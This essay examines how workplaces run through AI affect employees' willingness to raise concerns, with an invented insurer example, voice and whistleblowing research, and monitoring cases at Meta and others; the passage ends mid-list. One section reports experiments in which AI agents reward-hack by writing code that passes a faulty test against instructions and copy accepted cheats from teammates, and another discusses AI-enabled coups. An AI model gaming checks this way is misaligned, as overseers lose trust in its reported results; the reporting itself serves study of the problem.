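# Preserving human dissent in organizations run through AI systems

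## Speaking up, staying silent, and workplaces run through AI

Employee voice means raising a problem or an idea at work with someone who can act on it, when the job does not strictly require doing so. Employee silence means knowingly holding back a concern one could have raised. Management scholars and psychologists have studied both for decades and have usually assumed that the listener is human, as Tamme and Levin (2026) point out in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*.

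That assumption is getting weaker. In an AI-mediated workplace, AI systems carry, summarize, record or evaluate much of what staff say and do. People still notice when something is wrong, but their warning may pass through several pieces of software before it reaches anyone who could fix the problem, and the same software may record who sent it. AI companies are the best documented workplaces of this kind, though an insurer, a hospital or a government office can work the same way.

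In an invented example, a home insurer uses an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction) to settle claims for water damage. The agent compares the customer's account with the policy, then pays the claim, rejects it or refers it to a person. A claims handler who takes calls from customers disputing rejections sees eleven similar cases in one month. In each case, the customer had mentioned an old pipe, and the agent had classed the damage as gradual wear, which the policy excludes. The pipes had actually burst suddenly, which the policy covers. Most customers who get a rejection letter never call, so the handler suspects there are many more such cases.

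Every tool the handler could use to say so keeps a log. Email and chat run through an assistant that writes digests for managers. Software transcribes the team meeting. The claims system stamps each note with a name and a time, and counts how often each handler overrules the agent. The ethics hotline is a web form that the handler would open on a company laptop. Talking to the manager in person would leave no record, but the manager works in another city.

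The setting is realistic enough. In September 2026, the vendor CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims (Claims Journal, *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches*, 2026). The agent in the example makes decisions, which is further than some in the trade want AI to go, according to Davis (2026) in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*.

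### Why insiders matter

The handler is unusually well placed to see this fault. A customer sees one letter, an auditor sees a sample of files, and an insurance regulator sees mostly the complaints that customers bother to send. Lawmakers have reasoned the same way about insiders in general. The European Union's whistleblower protection law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), opens by stating that people who work for an organization are often the first to know of threats to the public interest that arise there.

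*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 fraud cases from 143 countries and territories. Some 43 percent of the frauds came to light through a tip, according to Professional Security's *fraud red flags and losses* (2026), and ACFE attributes 55 percent of the tips to employees, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all cases. Tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method, according to CFO Brew's *employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Even so, a typical fraud ran for twelve months before anyone detected it. These figures apply only loosely to faulty AI systems, because they cover only the frauds that somebody found and because people who steal try to hide it, whereas anyone who looks can see the rejected claims.

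Outsiders know even less about the companies that build AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, observes that most of what outsiders learn about a developer's practices comes from what the developer chooses to disclose. Employees are one of the few other sources.

### Voice and silence

The modern use of "voice" goes back to Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 treated it as a way of "changing the objectionable state of affairs" (quoted in Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018, *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*). The alternative was exit, which for an employee means leaving. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) narrowed the idea to the suggestions, concerns, opinions and information about problems that staff volunteer to people above them.

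Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which offers an idea for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns about something that harms or could harm the organization. The handler would use promotive voice to propose a better question for the claim form, and prohibitive voice to tell the head of claims that the agent is turning down valid claims. Warnings are riskier because they draw attention to harm and can cause conflict, and because managers tend to think less well of employees who challenge the way things are done, as MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues (2020) explain in *Who says there's a problem?*. A company can therefore receive many suggestions but very few warnings.

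Many definitions also require that the speaker intend to improve things. Wilkinson and Barry, who study industrial relations, object that this leaves out voice that workers use to challenge management or gain some say over their own work. A handler who reports the rejections partly out of anger at a system that replaced two colleagues still gives the insurer information it needs, so it seems better to leave motive out of the definition.

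People can only be silent about something they know, so a handler who never spotted the pattern is not being silent about it. Someone can also be silent about one matter while speaking up about another, even in a single sentence, as Lainidi, Jendeby and colleagues (2023) point out in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*. Their example is a person who makes a neutral remark about workplace behavior instead of reporting a colleague's misconduct. The handler might likewise tell the meeting that the agent "has been a bit strict lately". Software that counted contributions would count this remark even though it leaves out the warning.

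The phrase "when the job does not strictly require it" is hard to apply in borderline cases. Lainidi and colleagues doubt that speaking up is optional for a nurse or doctor who knows of a medical error, since concealing one has ethical and legal consequences. The same doubt arises for an overseer, a person whose job includes watching, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. If the insurer has given the handler that duty, a report about the agent is part of the job, though it may be no easier to make.

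### Whistleblowing, dissent and retaliation

Whistleblowing is when a current or former insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organization who can stop it. The standard academic definition, from *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control. Near and Miceli included people such as internal auditors, whose jobs require them to report, noting that they may still face unofficial pressure to keep quiet. Other scholars had reserved the word for people who go public, but Near and Miceli also counted internal complaints because internal and public complaints both challenge the authority of those in charge.

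The definition should include danger because a dangerous act may be legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an AI company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may pose a clear risk and violate company rules without breaking any law.

In dissent over a decision, the organization had the authority to decide as it did, but the employee thinks it decided badly. Near and Miceli did not count this as whistleblowing. They considered an employee who only suggests improvements to actions they dislike to be engaged in some other form of dissidence. The U.S. State Department makes the same distinction in its procedures. Its dissent channel is a formal route through which staff can challenge a decision and must receive an answer from someone senior. The department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) reserves the channel for disagreement about the substance of foreign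 policy and normally requires a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Complaints about law-breaking, mismanagement, fraud or waste go to the Inspector General, the department's internal investigator. Early dissent messages did raise waste and fraud, but the channel gradually narrowed to policy after the department set up the Inspector General's office in 1986 and Congress passed whistleblower laws, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023).

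From their desk, the claims handler can't tell whether the agent is misapplying the policy or following a strict but lawful reading of "wear" that an executive chose and had it configured to apply. In the first case, the insurer is refusing to pay money it owes, which calls for an investigation and a repair. In the second, the handler merely disagrees with the rule and needs a reasoned answer from somebody with the power to change it. If a reporting channel accepts only one of these cases, the handler has to work out which one it is before reporting, even though an inquiry would be needed to establish that.

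Retaliation is any harm done to a person because they reported, from dismissal to exclusion. The European Union's definition covers both acts and omissions, and both direct and indirect harm. Its examples include demotion, withheld training and a negative performance assessment. These count as retaliation only if they are linked to the report, and software can make that link hard to see. Suppose the handler spends two afternoons documenting the eleven cases, closes fewer claims that week, and gets a lower score from a program that measures speed. The handler is worse off even though nobody decided to punish them, and colleagues who see the score may conclude that reporting is risky.

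### Four things that AI does in an organization

First, AI carries and summarizes messages. Tamme and Levin describe how organizations increasingly use it to collect, analyze and route what employees tell them. They have proposed an experiment at a global consulting firm in which some consultants would hold a weekly conversation with an AI agent, others would have surveys and a human coach, and a third group would have no structured way to give input. They expect AI to gather and sort suggestions more consistently than a busy manager can, and perhaps to weaken the feeling of being heard. They have no results yet. At the insurer, the assistant that writes the digests plays this role between the handler and the head of claims.

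AI also records activity. Monitoring means collecting data electronically on staff activity or communication, for any purpose. Transcribing meetings therefore counts as monitoring even if the insurer does it only for people who missed them, and the transcript still shows who criticized the agent and when. Email left such records long before AI, but a manager had to find the time to read them. Software can now search a year of messages for any mention of old pipes.

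Records can easily be used for evaluation, where AI helps to rate people. The consulting firm in Tamme and Levin's proposal already rates its consultants, and the researchers plan to link those ratings to weekly survey data through an identifier that stays with each consultant. Although their purpose is research, the plan shows that an employer can hold feedback and ratings in a form that somebody could connect. The insurer's count of overruled decisions is a simpler case. A manager cannot tell from a high count alone whether the handler is careful, the handler is stubborn, or the agent is faulty.

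Finally, AI does work that staff used to do, which changes who is around to notice a fault. Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026) reports that the insurer Hippo designed its workflow to support 30 to 35 percent more claims with current staffing. If staff hours stay the same, that leaves about a quarter less human time for each claim. Staff may find it easier to report an agent's mistake, because they aren't accusing a colleague. But somebody senior chose the agent and may have committed a budget to it, which could make complaining harder.

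### The stages of a concern

Between the first suspicion and a corrected agent, a concern has to pass through four stages:

1. Noticed: someone sees the fault and recognizes it as one.
2. Voiced: that person, now the reporter, tells someone who can act.
3. Received: the message reaches that someone, who takes in what it means.
4. Acted on: the organization checks the concern, repairs the fault if there is one, and tells the reporter what it did.

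Near and Miceli described a similar path with four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and whether to report it, and the organization then decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. Their path has no separate stage for receiving the report. A model of an AI-mediated workplace needs one, because much can happen to a message on the way.

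A concern can fail at the first stage if nobody reviews the agent's rejections before they go out, because then only the disputed ones reach a person. It can also fail because the evidence is scattered. If four handlers had taken the eleven calls, each would have seen two or three odd cases and probably thought little of them. And as Near and Miceli argued, people are slower to conclude that something is wrong when the evidence is ambiguous. An agent that attaches a fluent explanation to every rejection could create a lot of ambiguity.

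At the second stage, the handler knows about the problem and has to decide whether to report it. Near and Miceli expected people to report only if the matter seems serious, they know where to take it, they believe reporting will work, and they see no other way to stop the activity. What the handler stands to lose also matters, as does psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or ridicule. The concern can be lost if the handler stays silent, softens it until it no longer sounds like a warning, or confides only in a colleague who has no power over the agent. Logging could encourage or discourage reporting, because it gives the handler proof of having raised the matter but also shows everyone else who raised it.

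An employee can voice a concern and still not be heard. The assistant might summarize the handler's message as "feedback on the claims tool" and group it with forty complaints about slow loading. Or the warning might arrive intact in a long digest, and the manager might skip past it. Leaders cannot attend to everything, and MacMillan and colleagues suggest that organizations may contain "opaque zones", where employees are unlikely to warn leaders and leaders would not pay attention if they did. These lost warnings are easy to overlook because the handler sees that the message was delivered and the manager doesn't remember receiving a warning.

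Failures at the last stage, acting on a concern, are more visible. According to Lainidi and colleagues, inquiries into failures of medical care have found that organizations often did not act on concerns staff had raised until disaster struck. In a milder case, the insurer could pay the eleven customers but leave the agent's rule unchanged, which would close the tickets without fixing the fault. An organization can also act on a concern without agreeing with it. The handler may have misread the policy, in which case the right response is an explanation. The European Union separates the duty of "follow-up", which means assessing a report and, where relevant, addressing the breach, from the duty of "feedback", which means telling the reporter what was done and why.

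Failure at the fourth stage also affects the second. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* (2026) lists routinely failing to respond to suggestions among the management practices that researchers most often connect with silence. A handler who gets no reply about the pipes learns that warnings at this insurer can go unanswered, and so does anyone the handler tells.

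## How staff decide whether to speak, and how many are left to do so

The claims handler who has found eleven suspicious rejections now has to decide whether to tell anyone. Much of the research on that decision fits a simple rule. A person speaks up when

p × B > q × L + c

where p is the chance that speaking fixes the problem, B is how much the speaker values a fix, q is the chance of retaliation, L is how much retaliation would cost the speaker, and c is the effort of reporting. B, L and c can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one.

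Suppose the handler values a corrected agent at 10 and sees a 30 percent chance of getting one by speaking, for an expected gain of 3. Retaliation would be a loss of 40, because losing a job would matter much more to the handler than getting the agent corrected. At a 5 percent chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 2, and the effort of writing up the cases adds 0.5. The handler speaks because the expected gain of 3 is larger than the combined loss of 2.5.

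The margin is narrow. If q rises to 0.10, perhaps because the handler remembers that every message leaves a log, the expected loss becomes 4.5 and the handler stays silent out of fear. If q stays at 0.05 but p falls to 0.2, the expected gain drops to 2 and the handler stays silent because speaking seems futile. Better protection can partly make up for low hopes. With p at 0.2, the handler would still speak if q were below 0.0375. But once p falls below 0.05, the expected gain no longer covers even the effort of reporting, so no amount of protection would help.

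B is the value of a fix to the speaker, which may be tiny compared with its value to everyone else. Customers could be losing large sums in unpaid claims, but those losses affect the handler's decision only as far as the handler cares about them. Each employee can therefore have good reason to stay silent even when that silence costs customers a lot of money.

### Fear and futility

Amy Edmondson, a management scholar, proposed two similar conditions in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). People are likely to reveal their errors if they believe that the team won't reject them and that it can use the information. These correspond roughly to a low q and a high p. Edmondson calls the first belief psychological safety and distinguishes it from cohesion, since members of a close-knit team may be reluctant to disagree.

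Psychological safety can also vary widely under one employer. In an earlier study of medication errors, a nurse told Edmondson that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" Presumably both teams worked under the same official policy.

Edmondson then studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors. A team's confidence in its own abilities made no further difference once Edmondson accounted for safety. This is weak evidence that fear matters more than futility, because confidence in one's team is a poor measure of p. The handler may think highly of the claims team and still doubt that head office will change the agent.

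Researchers who ask more directly about futility often find it. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise a concern they thought important. In the whole sample, 30 percent feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5 percent feared damage to their working relationships, 25 percent thought speaking would make no difference, and 22.5 percent feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion. The sample is small and probably more ambitious than most workforces, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

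The interviews show that L can consist largely of social losses. Milliken and colleagues describe how these losses could build on each other. An employee known as a troublemaker loses credibility, colleagues leave them out of discussions, and the employee's work suffers because it depended on their colleagues' cooperation. The career damage then looks like the result of poor performance, as the handler's lower speed score would, and is hard to prevent with a rule against retaliation.

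Three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan also suggest that employees stay silent because speaking up seems futile. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that the studies, which included a laboratory experiment and surveys of healthcare workers and employees in other industries, found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear. Whether apathy or fear matters more probably depends on the message. Morrison's 2014 review reports that psychological safety is more closely tied to giving warnings than to making suggestions, which makes sense if suggestions carry little risk.

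Warnings may also have a higher p. Supervisors tend to react worse to them, but *Putting Out Burning Fires* (Romney, Newton and Ulrich, 2025) found that warnings create a sense of urgency that gets supervisors to act. The study covered 555 occasions over four years when employees of a high-speed transit system raised a problem or an idea. Tamme and Levin report that supervisors carried out 83.1 percent of the urgent ones, compared with 71.1 percent on average. An experiment in which participants recalled past episodes also supported urgency as the explanation.

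If the handler could count on a p of 0.7, speaking would make sense even at a 16 percent chance of retaliation. But the transit system had a formal process for collecting and tracking such issues, and many workplaces lack anything similar. The 555 episodes also include only what employees chose to raise, and employees may well have kept quiet about problems they thought nobody would fix.

### Rules that nobody states

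The decision rule makes the choice look more deliberate than it often is. Milliken and colleagues compared their interviewees' reasoning to an expected-utility calculation, but argued that the comparison leaves out emotion. A frightened person more easily recalls stories of people who suffered for speaking up, so may overestimate q.

Some employees stay silent without first weighing the risks and benefits of speaking up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) interviewed staff at a large corporation and then ran three further studies of the beliefs people take for granted about speaking up. These beliefs were widespread and helped explain silence beyond what other factors explained. An employee who holds them may feel no particular fear. Voice can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place", according to a passage from the paper quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees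 keep their mouths shut*.

Detert and Edmondson identified five beliefs about speaking up. The first two are that speaking up harms a career and that whoever helped create a procedure will take criticism of it personally. Employees also think they should not embarrass the boss in front of the group, or bypass the boss by raising a problem with more senior people. Agility Visual, a consultancy, summarizes the last belief as the idea that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.

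The belief about data and solutions seems especially likely to silence people who work alongside AI. The handler has eleven cases out of an unknown total, cannot see how the agent reached its decisions, and does not know how to repair it. An engineer with access to all the claims could find out in an afternoon, but only if somebody mentions the problem. If the insurer wants to hear about faults in its agent, it may have to tell staff that a handful of odd cases is enough reason to speak up.

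### What thirty whistleblowers can show

Most research on voice leaves out people who go to a regulator or a journalist. Morrison's later review of 158 papers, for example, excludes external whistleblowing. Beri and Baker (2026) studied such people in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases, dated 1978 to 2020, at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and consulted interviews and press reports on each. Where they could not establish a fact for every case, they gave a range.

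At least 87 percent of these 30 whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive for 27 percent and a grudge for at least 33 percent. Fear of retaliation discouraged 43 to 83 percent, doubt that anyone would act discouraged 40 to 83 percent, and the social consequences discouraged 47 to 77 percent. All of them reported anyway, and 57 to 67 percent suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent, and at least four people received death threats.

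With a q of 0.6, the handler's expected cost would be 24.5, so even a guaranteed fix worth 10 would not justify speaking. With a p of 0.3, B would have to be about 82 to justify it. The whistleblowers' moral motives suggest that some of them cared that much. Others may have underestimated the danger.

But 0.6 is a bad estimate of q for an ordinary employee. The lists came from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and they contain only famous cases in which the report succeeded. An employee whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem is unlikely to appear on them. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they would also need cases of failed reports and of wrongdoing that nobody reported to explain why some people speak and others stay silent. They suspect that fame also explains why only 13 percent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity.

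The finding about where people took their reports is better supported, because earlier research on whistleblowers found the same pattern. Half of the 30 first reported to someone inside the organization and half to someone outside, but at least 83 percent made their final report to an outsider. The decision rule offers an explanation, since a failed internal report lowers the chance that another one will work, and the threat of retaliation deters people less once it has already happened. People whose employer ignores a warning may therefore take it to a regulator next.

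### The number of witnesses

A concern can reach management as long as one person who knows about it speaks. Suppose that each witness has a 5 percent chance of speaking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n witnesses speaks is then 1 − 0.95^n, which is 64 percent for 20 witnesses and 14 percent for 3. If the insurer cut its claims team from 20 people to 3, the fault would be much more likely to go unmentioned, even if each remaining handler were as willing to speak as before.

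People who only hear about a problem can count as witnesses too. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analyzed more than two million reports that employees made through the internal systems of publicly traded U.S. companies, and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than on firsthand ones. A handler who confides in a colleague therefore creates another possible reporter, but a smaller team has fewer colleagues to confide in.

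The assumption of independence is wrong, though, because witnesses in one workplace often have the same manager and have heard the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had stayed silent said that coworkers knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Suppose that in half of all workplaces nobody dares to speak, while in the other half each witness has a 10 percent chance of speaking. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 20 witnesses speaks falls from 64 to 44 percent, because adding witnesses doesn't help in a workplace where nobody dares to speak.

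Witnesses also leave it to each other to speak up. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) argues that employees are less likely to raise an issue that many of their coworkers know about. The researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at an electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults (Maryland Smith, 2019). The effect remained after they accounted for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking would make a difference. Each person feels less obliged to step forward, according to Maryland Smith's *Rumors, Open Secrets and Tesla's Blind Spot*, so the effect seems to change B in the rule rather than p or q.

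Game theorists model this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every witness gains 3 if at least one of them speaks, but each one who speaks loses 2.5. A lone witness always speaks. With two or more witnesses, each speaks with the probability s that makes speaking and waiting equally attractive, so (1 − s)^(n − 1) = 2.5/3, where n is the number of witnesses. With 3 witnesses, s is about 9 percent and the chance that somebody speaks is 24 percent. With 20, s is about 1 percent and the chance is 17 percent, so adding witnesses makes silence more likely.

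| Assumption | Chance that someone speaks, 3 witnesses | Chance that someone speaks, 20 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently, at 5 percent | 14% | 64% |
| Half of workplaces are silent, 10 percent in the rest | 14% | 44% |
| Each would rather leave it to someone else | 24% | 17% |

Real workplaces probably fall between these cases. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that people calculate coolly and know how many others are waiting. It also leaves out encouragement. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* found that seeing a coworker speak up inspired observers to do so themselves, both in a study that followed people's daily experience and in an experiment. The three calculations also leave out a drawback of small teams. When only three people could have known about the rejected claims, a manager can easily guess who complained, which raises q.

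Cutting the number of witnesses therefore does the most harm where staff feel safe enough to make up their own minds. It does less harm where everyone is afraid, because the organization was not hearing much from staff anyway. In all three models, the chance that a human witness speaks is zero when software does the work and no person sees it.

### Replacing people who could refuse

Staff can also refuse to take part in something they think is wrong. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Each group can limit what a leader does by withholding its help. If AI becomes able to do their work, and its makers build it to obey the leader, the leader no longer needs their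 help and that limit disappears.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about small groups seizing control of a state, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the insurer. Suppose an executive wants to reject valid claims to save money. With 20 human handlers, the executive has to instruct all of them, and some will recognize the instruction as improper. Those who do could object, apply it halfheartedly, or keep a copy for the regulator. With an AI agent, the executive only has to have its configuration changed, perhaps by one engineer.

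Employees may be a weaker check than this suggests. Most of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet about far smaller matters than a coup. Refusal is also harder than reporting in one respect, because a single report can bring in an investigator, but if a single handler refuses to reject a claim, the manager can pass the file to someone else. Refusal works mainly when many people refuse at once or when the person refusing is hard to replace.

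A leader planning something improper cannot know in advance which staff will go along with it. That uncertainty may deter some plans that nobody ever hears about, so counting actual refusals would understate the value of having people who could refuse. The uncertainty disappears if the workforce is an AI system whose obedience the leader can test beforehand.

The argument also depends on the AI being obedient, which it need not be. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. An AI agent has no salary to lose and no colleagues to call it a troublemaker, so most of what deters staff from speaking up does not apply to it. If agents reliably objected to improper instructions, replacing staff with them might increase the number of objections.

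### Whether AI agents would object instead

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the best available test of that hope. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. He instructed them not to use special tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Agents cheated by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test required.

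Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record labeled it "accepted" than when the record labeled it as rejected or gave it no label. In their written reasoning, they often cited the acceptance as grounds for copying. Vaid also used a probe, a tool that detects particular content in a model's internal activity, on one small open model. On a scale from 0, for working alone, to 1, for an explicit statement that cheating was allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49.

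Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the record still contained a method that worked, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

These results matter for the witness calculation because agents that run on the same model can fail together. Twenty copies may be closer to one witness than to twenty, since whatever misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest. Cheating also spread along chains of contacts. In networks of 256 agents, with one agent that Vaid had set up to cheat, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule.

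Copies can also behave well together. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so at least one current model can object consistently while its teammates break a rule. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. An insurer that relied on its agents to object would have to test the model it used on insurance claims and retest it after each update.

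Warnings from honest agents helped, but their effect depended heavily on whether the record already showed the cheat as accepted. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents still cheated when the record gave the cheat no label, and 82 percent did when the record showed it as accepted. In a separate experiment with an unlabeled record and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent with an added line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance.

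The experiments differ from the work of a claims department. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. No executive ordered the agents to do anything improper. They broke a written rule after seeing that the system accepted such work, so the results are better evidence of whether agents resist a bad precedent than of whether they would refuse a bad order. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a large team of agents provides many independent objections.

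An agent's objection also has to reach someone who can act on it. Vaid describes a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to stop it spreading. If the insurer's agent flagged its own reading of "wear" as doubtful, a person would still have to read the flag and have the authority to change the rule. In a department with three handlers left, that person might have thousands of other flags to read.

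## What workplace AI records and how employers use it

How much the claims handler risks by complaining depends partly on what happens to the insurer's records. Software captures what staff do and write. Another program turns these records into a score, a summary or a judgment, which someone can use to make a decision.

### What the software captures

Employers use digital tools to track where staff are and how quickly they finish tasks, and some can access the cameras on work phones and laptops, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026). Other programs log keystrokes, mouse movements, browsing and the contents of the screen. The British insurer L&G, which handles more than 20 million customer interactions a year, uses Microsoft's software to transcribe calls and summarize cases, according to Microsoft. In 500 American restaurants, Burger King is piloting an AI assistant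 that listens through employees' headsets for phrases such as "please" and "thank you".

AI assistants add a newer kind of record, the questions staff type into them. Suppose the handler pastes the eleven rejected claims into the company's assistant and asks whether the agent is misreading the policy. If the insurer keeps those prompts, it has a written record of the handler's concern before the handler has decided whether to complain.

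### How text becomes a score

TELUS Digital, which runs customer service for other companies, describes a scoring tool with two layers. One applies fixed rules, such as checking whether an employee said a required phrase. The other uses a language model to infer what the employee meant, even if they didn't use the expected keywords. The insurer could use the rules to check whether the handler told a customer about the right to appeal, and the language model to assess whether the handler seemed to agree that the rejection was wrong.

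The software company Level AI advertises that each of its automated scores comes with an explanation, timestamps and quotations from the call. This evidence would help an employee contest a bad score, if the employee can see it. Level AI also claims over 90 percent agreement with expert human scorers, even on complex questions. If agreement were 90 percent on each of 50 criteria, the software and an expert would differ on about five criteria per call.

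Judgments of mood are harder to check. An employer can use a transcript to check whether the handler apologized to a customer, but not whether the handler felt resentful. Microsoft's software can analyze tone and sentiment. Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the survey software company Qualtrics, says in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that language models can estimate how strongly employees feel about an issue and what they intend.

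### Text that nobody had time to read

Employers had much of this material before language models but could not afford to have people go through it. MaxContact, which sells call-scoring software, says that scoring one call by hand takes 30 minutes and that reviewers check about 5 percent of calls on average.

Software can go through all eleven of the handler's disputed calls. If the insurer's reviewers instead picked 5 percent of calls at random, they would have a 43 percent chance of hearing at least one of the eleven and only a 10 percent chance of hearing two or more. A single odd case would probably not make them suspect a pattern.

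Complete coverage could therefore expose the faulty agent even if nobody complains. TELUS Digital's tool sorts conversations by topic, and a similar tool could show that many customers with rejected claims mention burst pipes. But the insurer could also use the same transcripts to list every handler who has criticized the agent to a customer, so the outcome depends on what someone at the insurer thinks to look for.

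Searching by meaning also catches more than searching for words. Some corporate software checks whether employees write "union" in their emails, according to Portside's *'Constantly Monitored'*. A search for that word would miss a message that suggests meeting after work to talk about pay, but a language model could flag it. Existing protections may not cover this. The DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University mentions a union agreement that forbids using keyword searches to track calls, but it is unclear whether such a clause would apply to a model that searches by subject.

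### Who sees the results, and what they decide

People other than direct managers may also see the data that monitoring software collects. Researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it, according to ABC News.

A company's AI search tool can let a manager ask about a particular employee. A New York Times employee told The Verge that a manager could query Glean, which searches internal documents, about the employee's contributions, including drafts and comments. The employee also said that Glean generates falsehoods. *New York Times accused of unlawful AI monitoring of unionised workers* (Stephens, 2026) reports that the staff's union, the NewsGuild, has filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge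 against the newspaper over AI monitoring. The union also suspects that managers used Glean to write disciplinary notices, but its evidence, the notices' style and format, is weak.

Tracking data can affect a worker's evaluation even when it omits the reasons behind the numbers. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, told the Associated Press that an employer tracked the length of calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why each patient took so long. Duong often brought in interpreters for patients with limited English, which presumably lengthened the appointments, but a record of minutes alone would not show this.

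### How common monitoring is

The most specific figures come from a survey of 1,500 American employers and 1,500 employees compiled by High5, a training firm. By February 2025, about 74 percent of employers used online tracking or AI-assisted monitoring, according to the Miami Herald. About 62 percent logged web browsing, and 59 percent tracked screens in real time.

The 74 percent figure covers everything from simple browsing logs to AI that scores staff, so it doesn't show how many employers use language models to interpret what people write. It also predates the 2026 cases described below. MaxContact's estimate that reviewers check 5 percent of calls calls for some caution too, because the company sells software to check the rest.

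It is even less clear how many employers tell their staff. The Miami Herald claims, without giving a count, that workers mostly find out by accident. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, gave the Associated Press no count either, but said that many employers are open about their tools and involve employee boards in reviewing them, while others rank and score people without telling them.

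### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta's Model Capability Initiative recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. Meta explained in an internal announcement that models were good at coding but still lacked basic computer skills such as choosing from dropdown menus (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Meta maintained that the data was "not used for any other purpose" (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026).

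Meta announced the program to staff in April 2026 and at first gave them no way to opt out. Employees worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their own replacements. More than 1,500 had signed a petition against it by early June, and the total later passed 1,800, about 2 percent of Meta's workforce at the time.

In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request an exemption, though Hale thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request (*'We have heard your concerns'*, 2026). The petitioners still wanted the company to scrap the program.

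Later that month, an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, which included private conversations, and Meta suspended the program. The protest had won concessions, but the recording stopped only after this security failure. The failure showed that a promise about how data will be used offers little protection if the company cannot control who sees it.

The program was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company has not said how it used the data or whether it trained any models on it.

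### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In April 2026, Meta also announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On July 13, 26 of the employees it had selected sued. They allege that Meta used a "constellation" of AI-assisted systems to score, rank and choose people, according to Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*. The alleged systems include:

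- Metamate, an internal AI assistant
- "second brain" agents trained on employees' messages and documents
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content, browsing, messages and email
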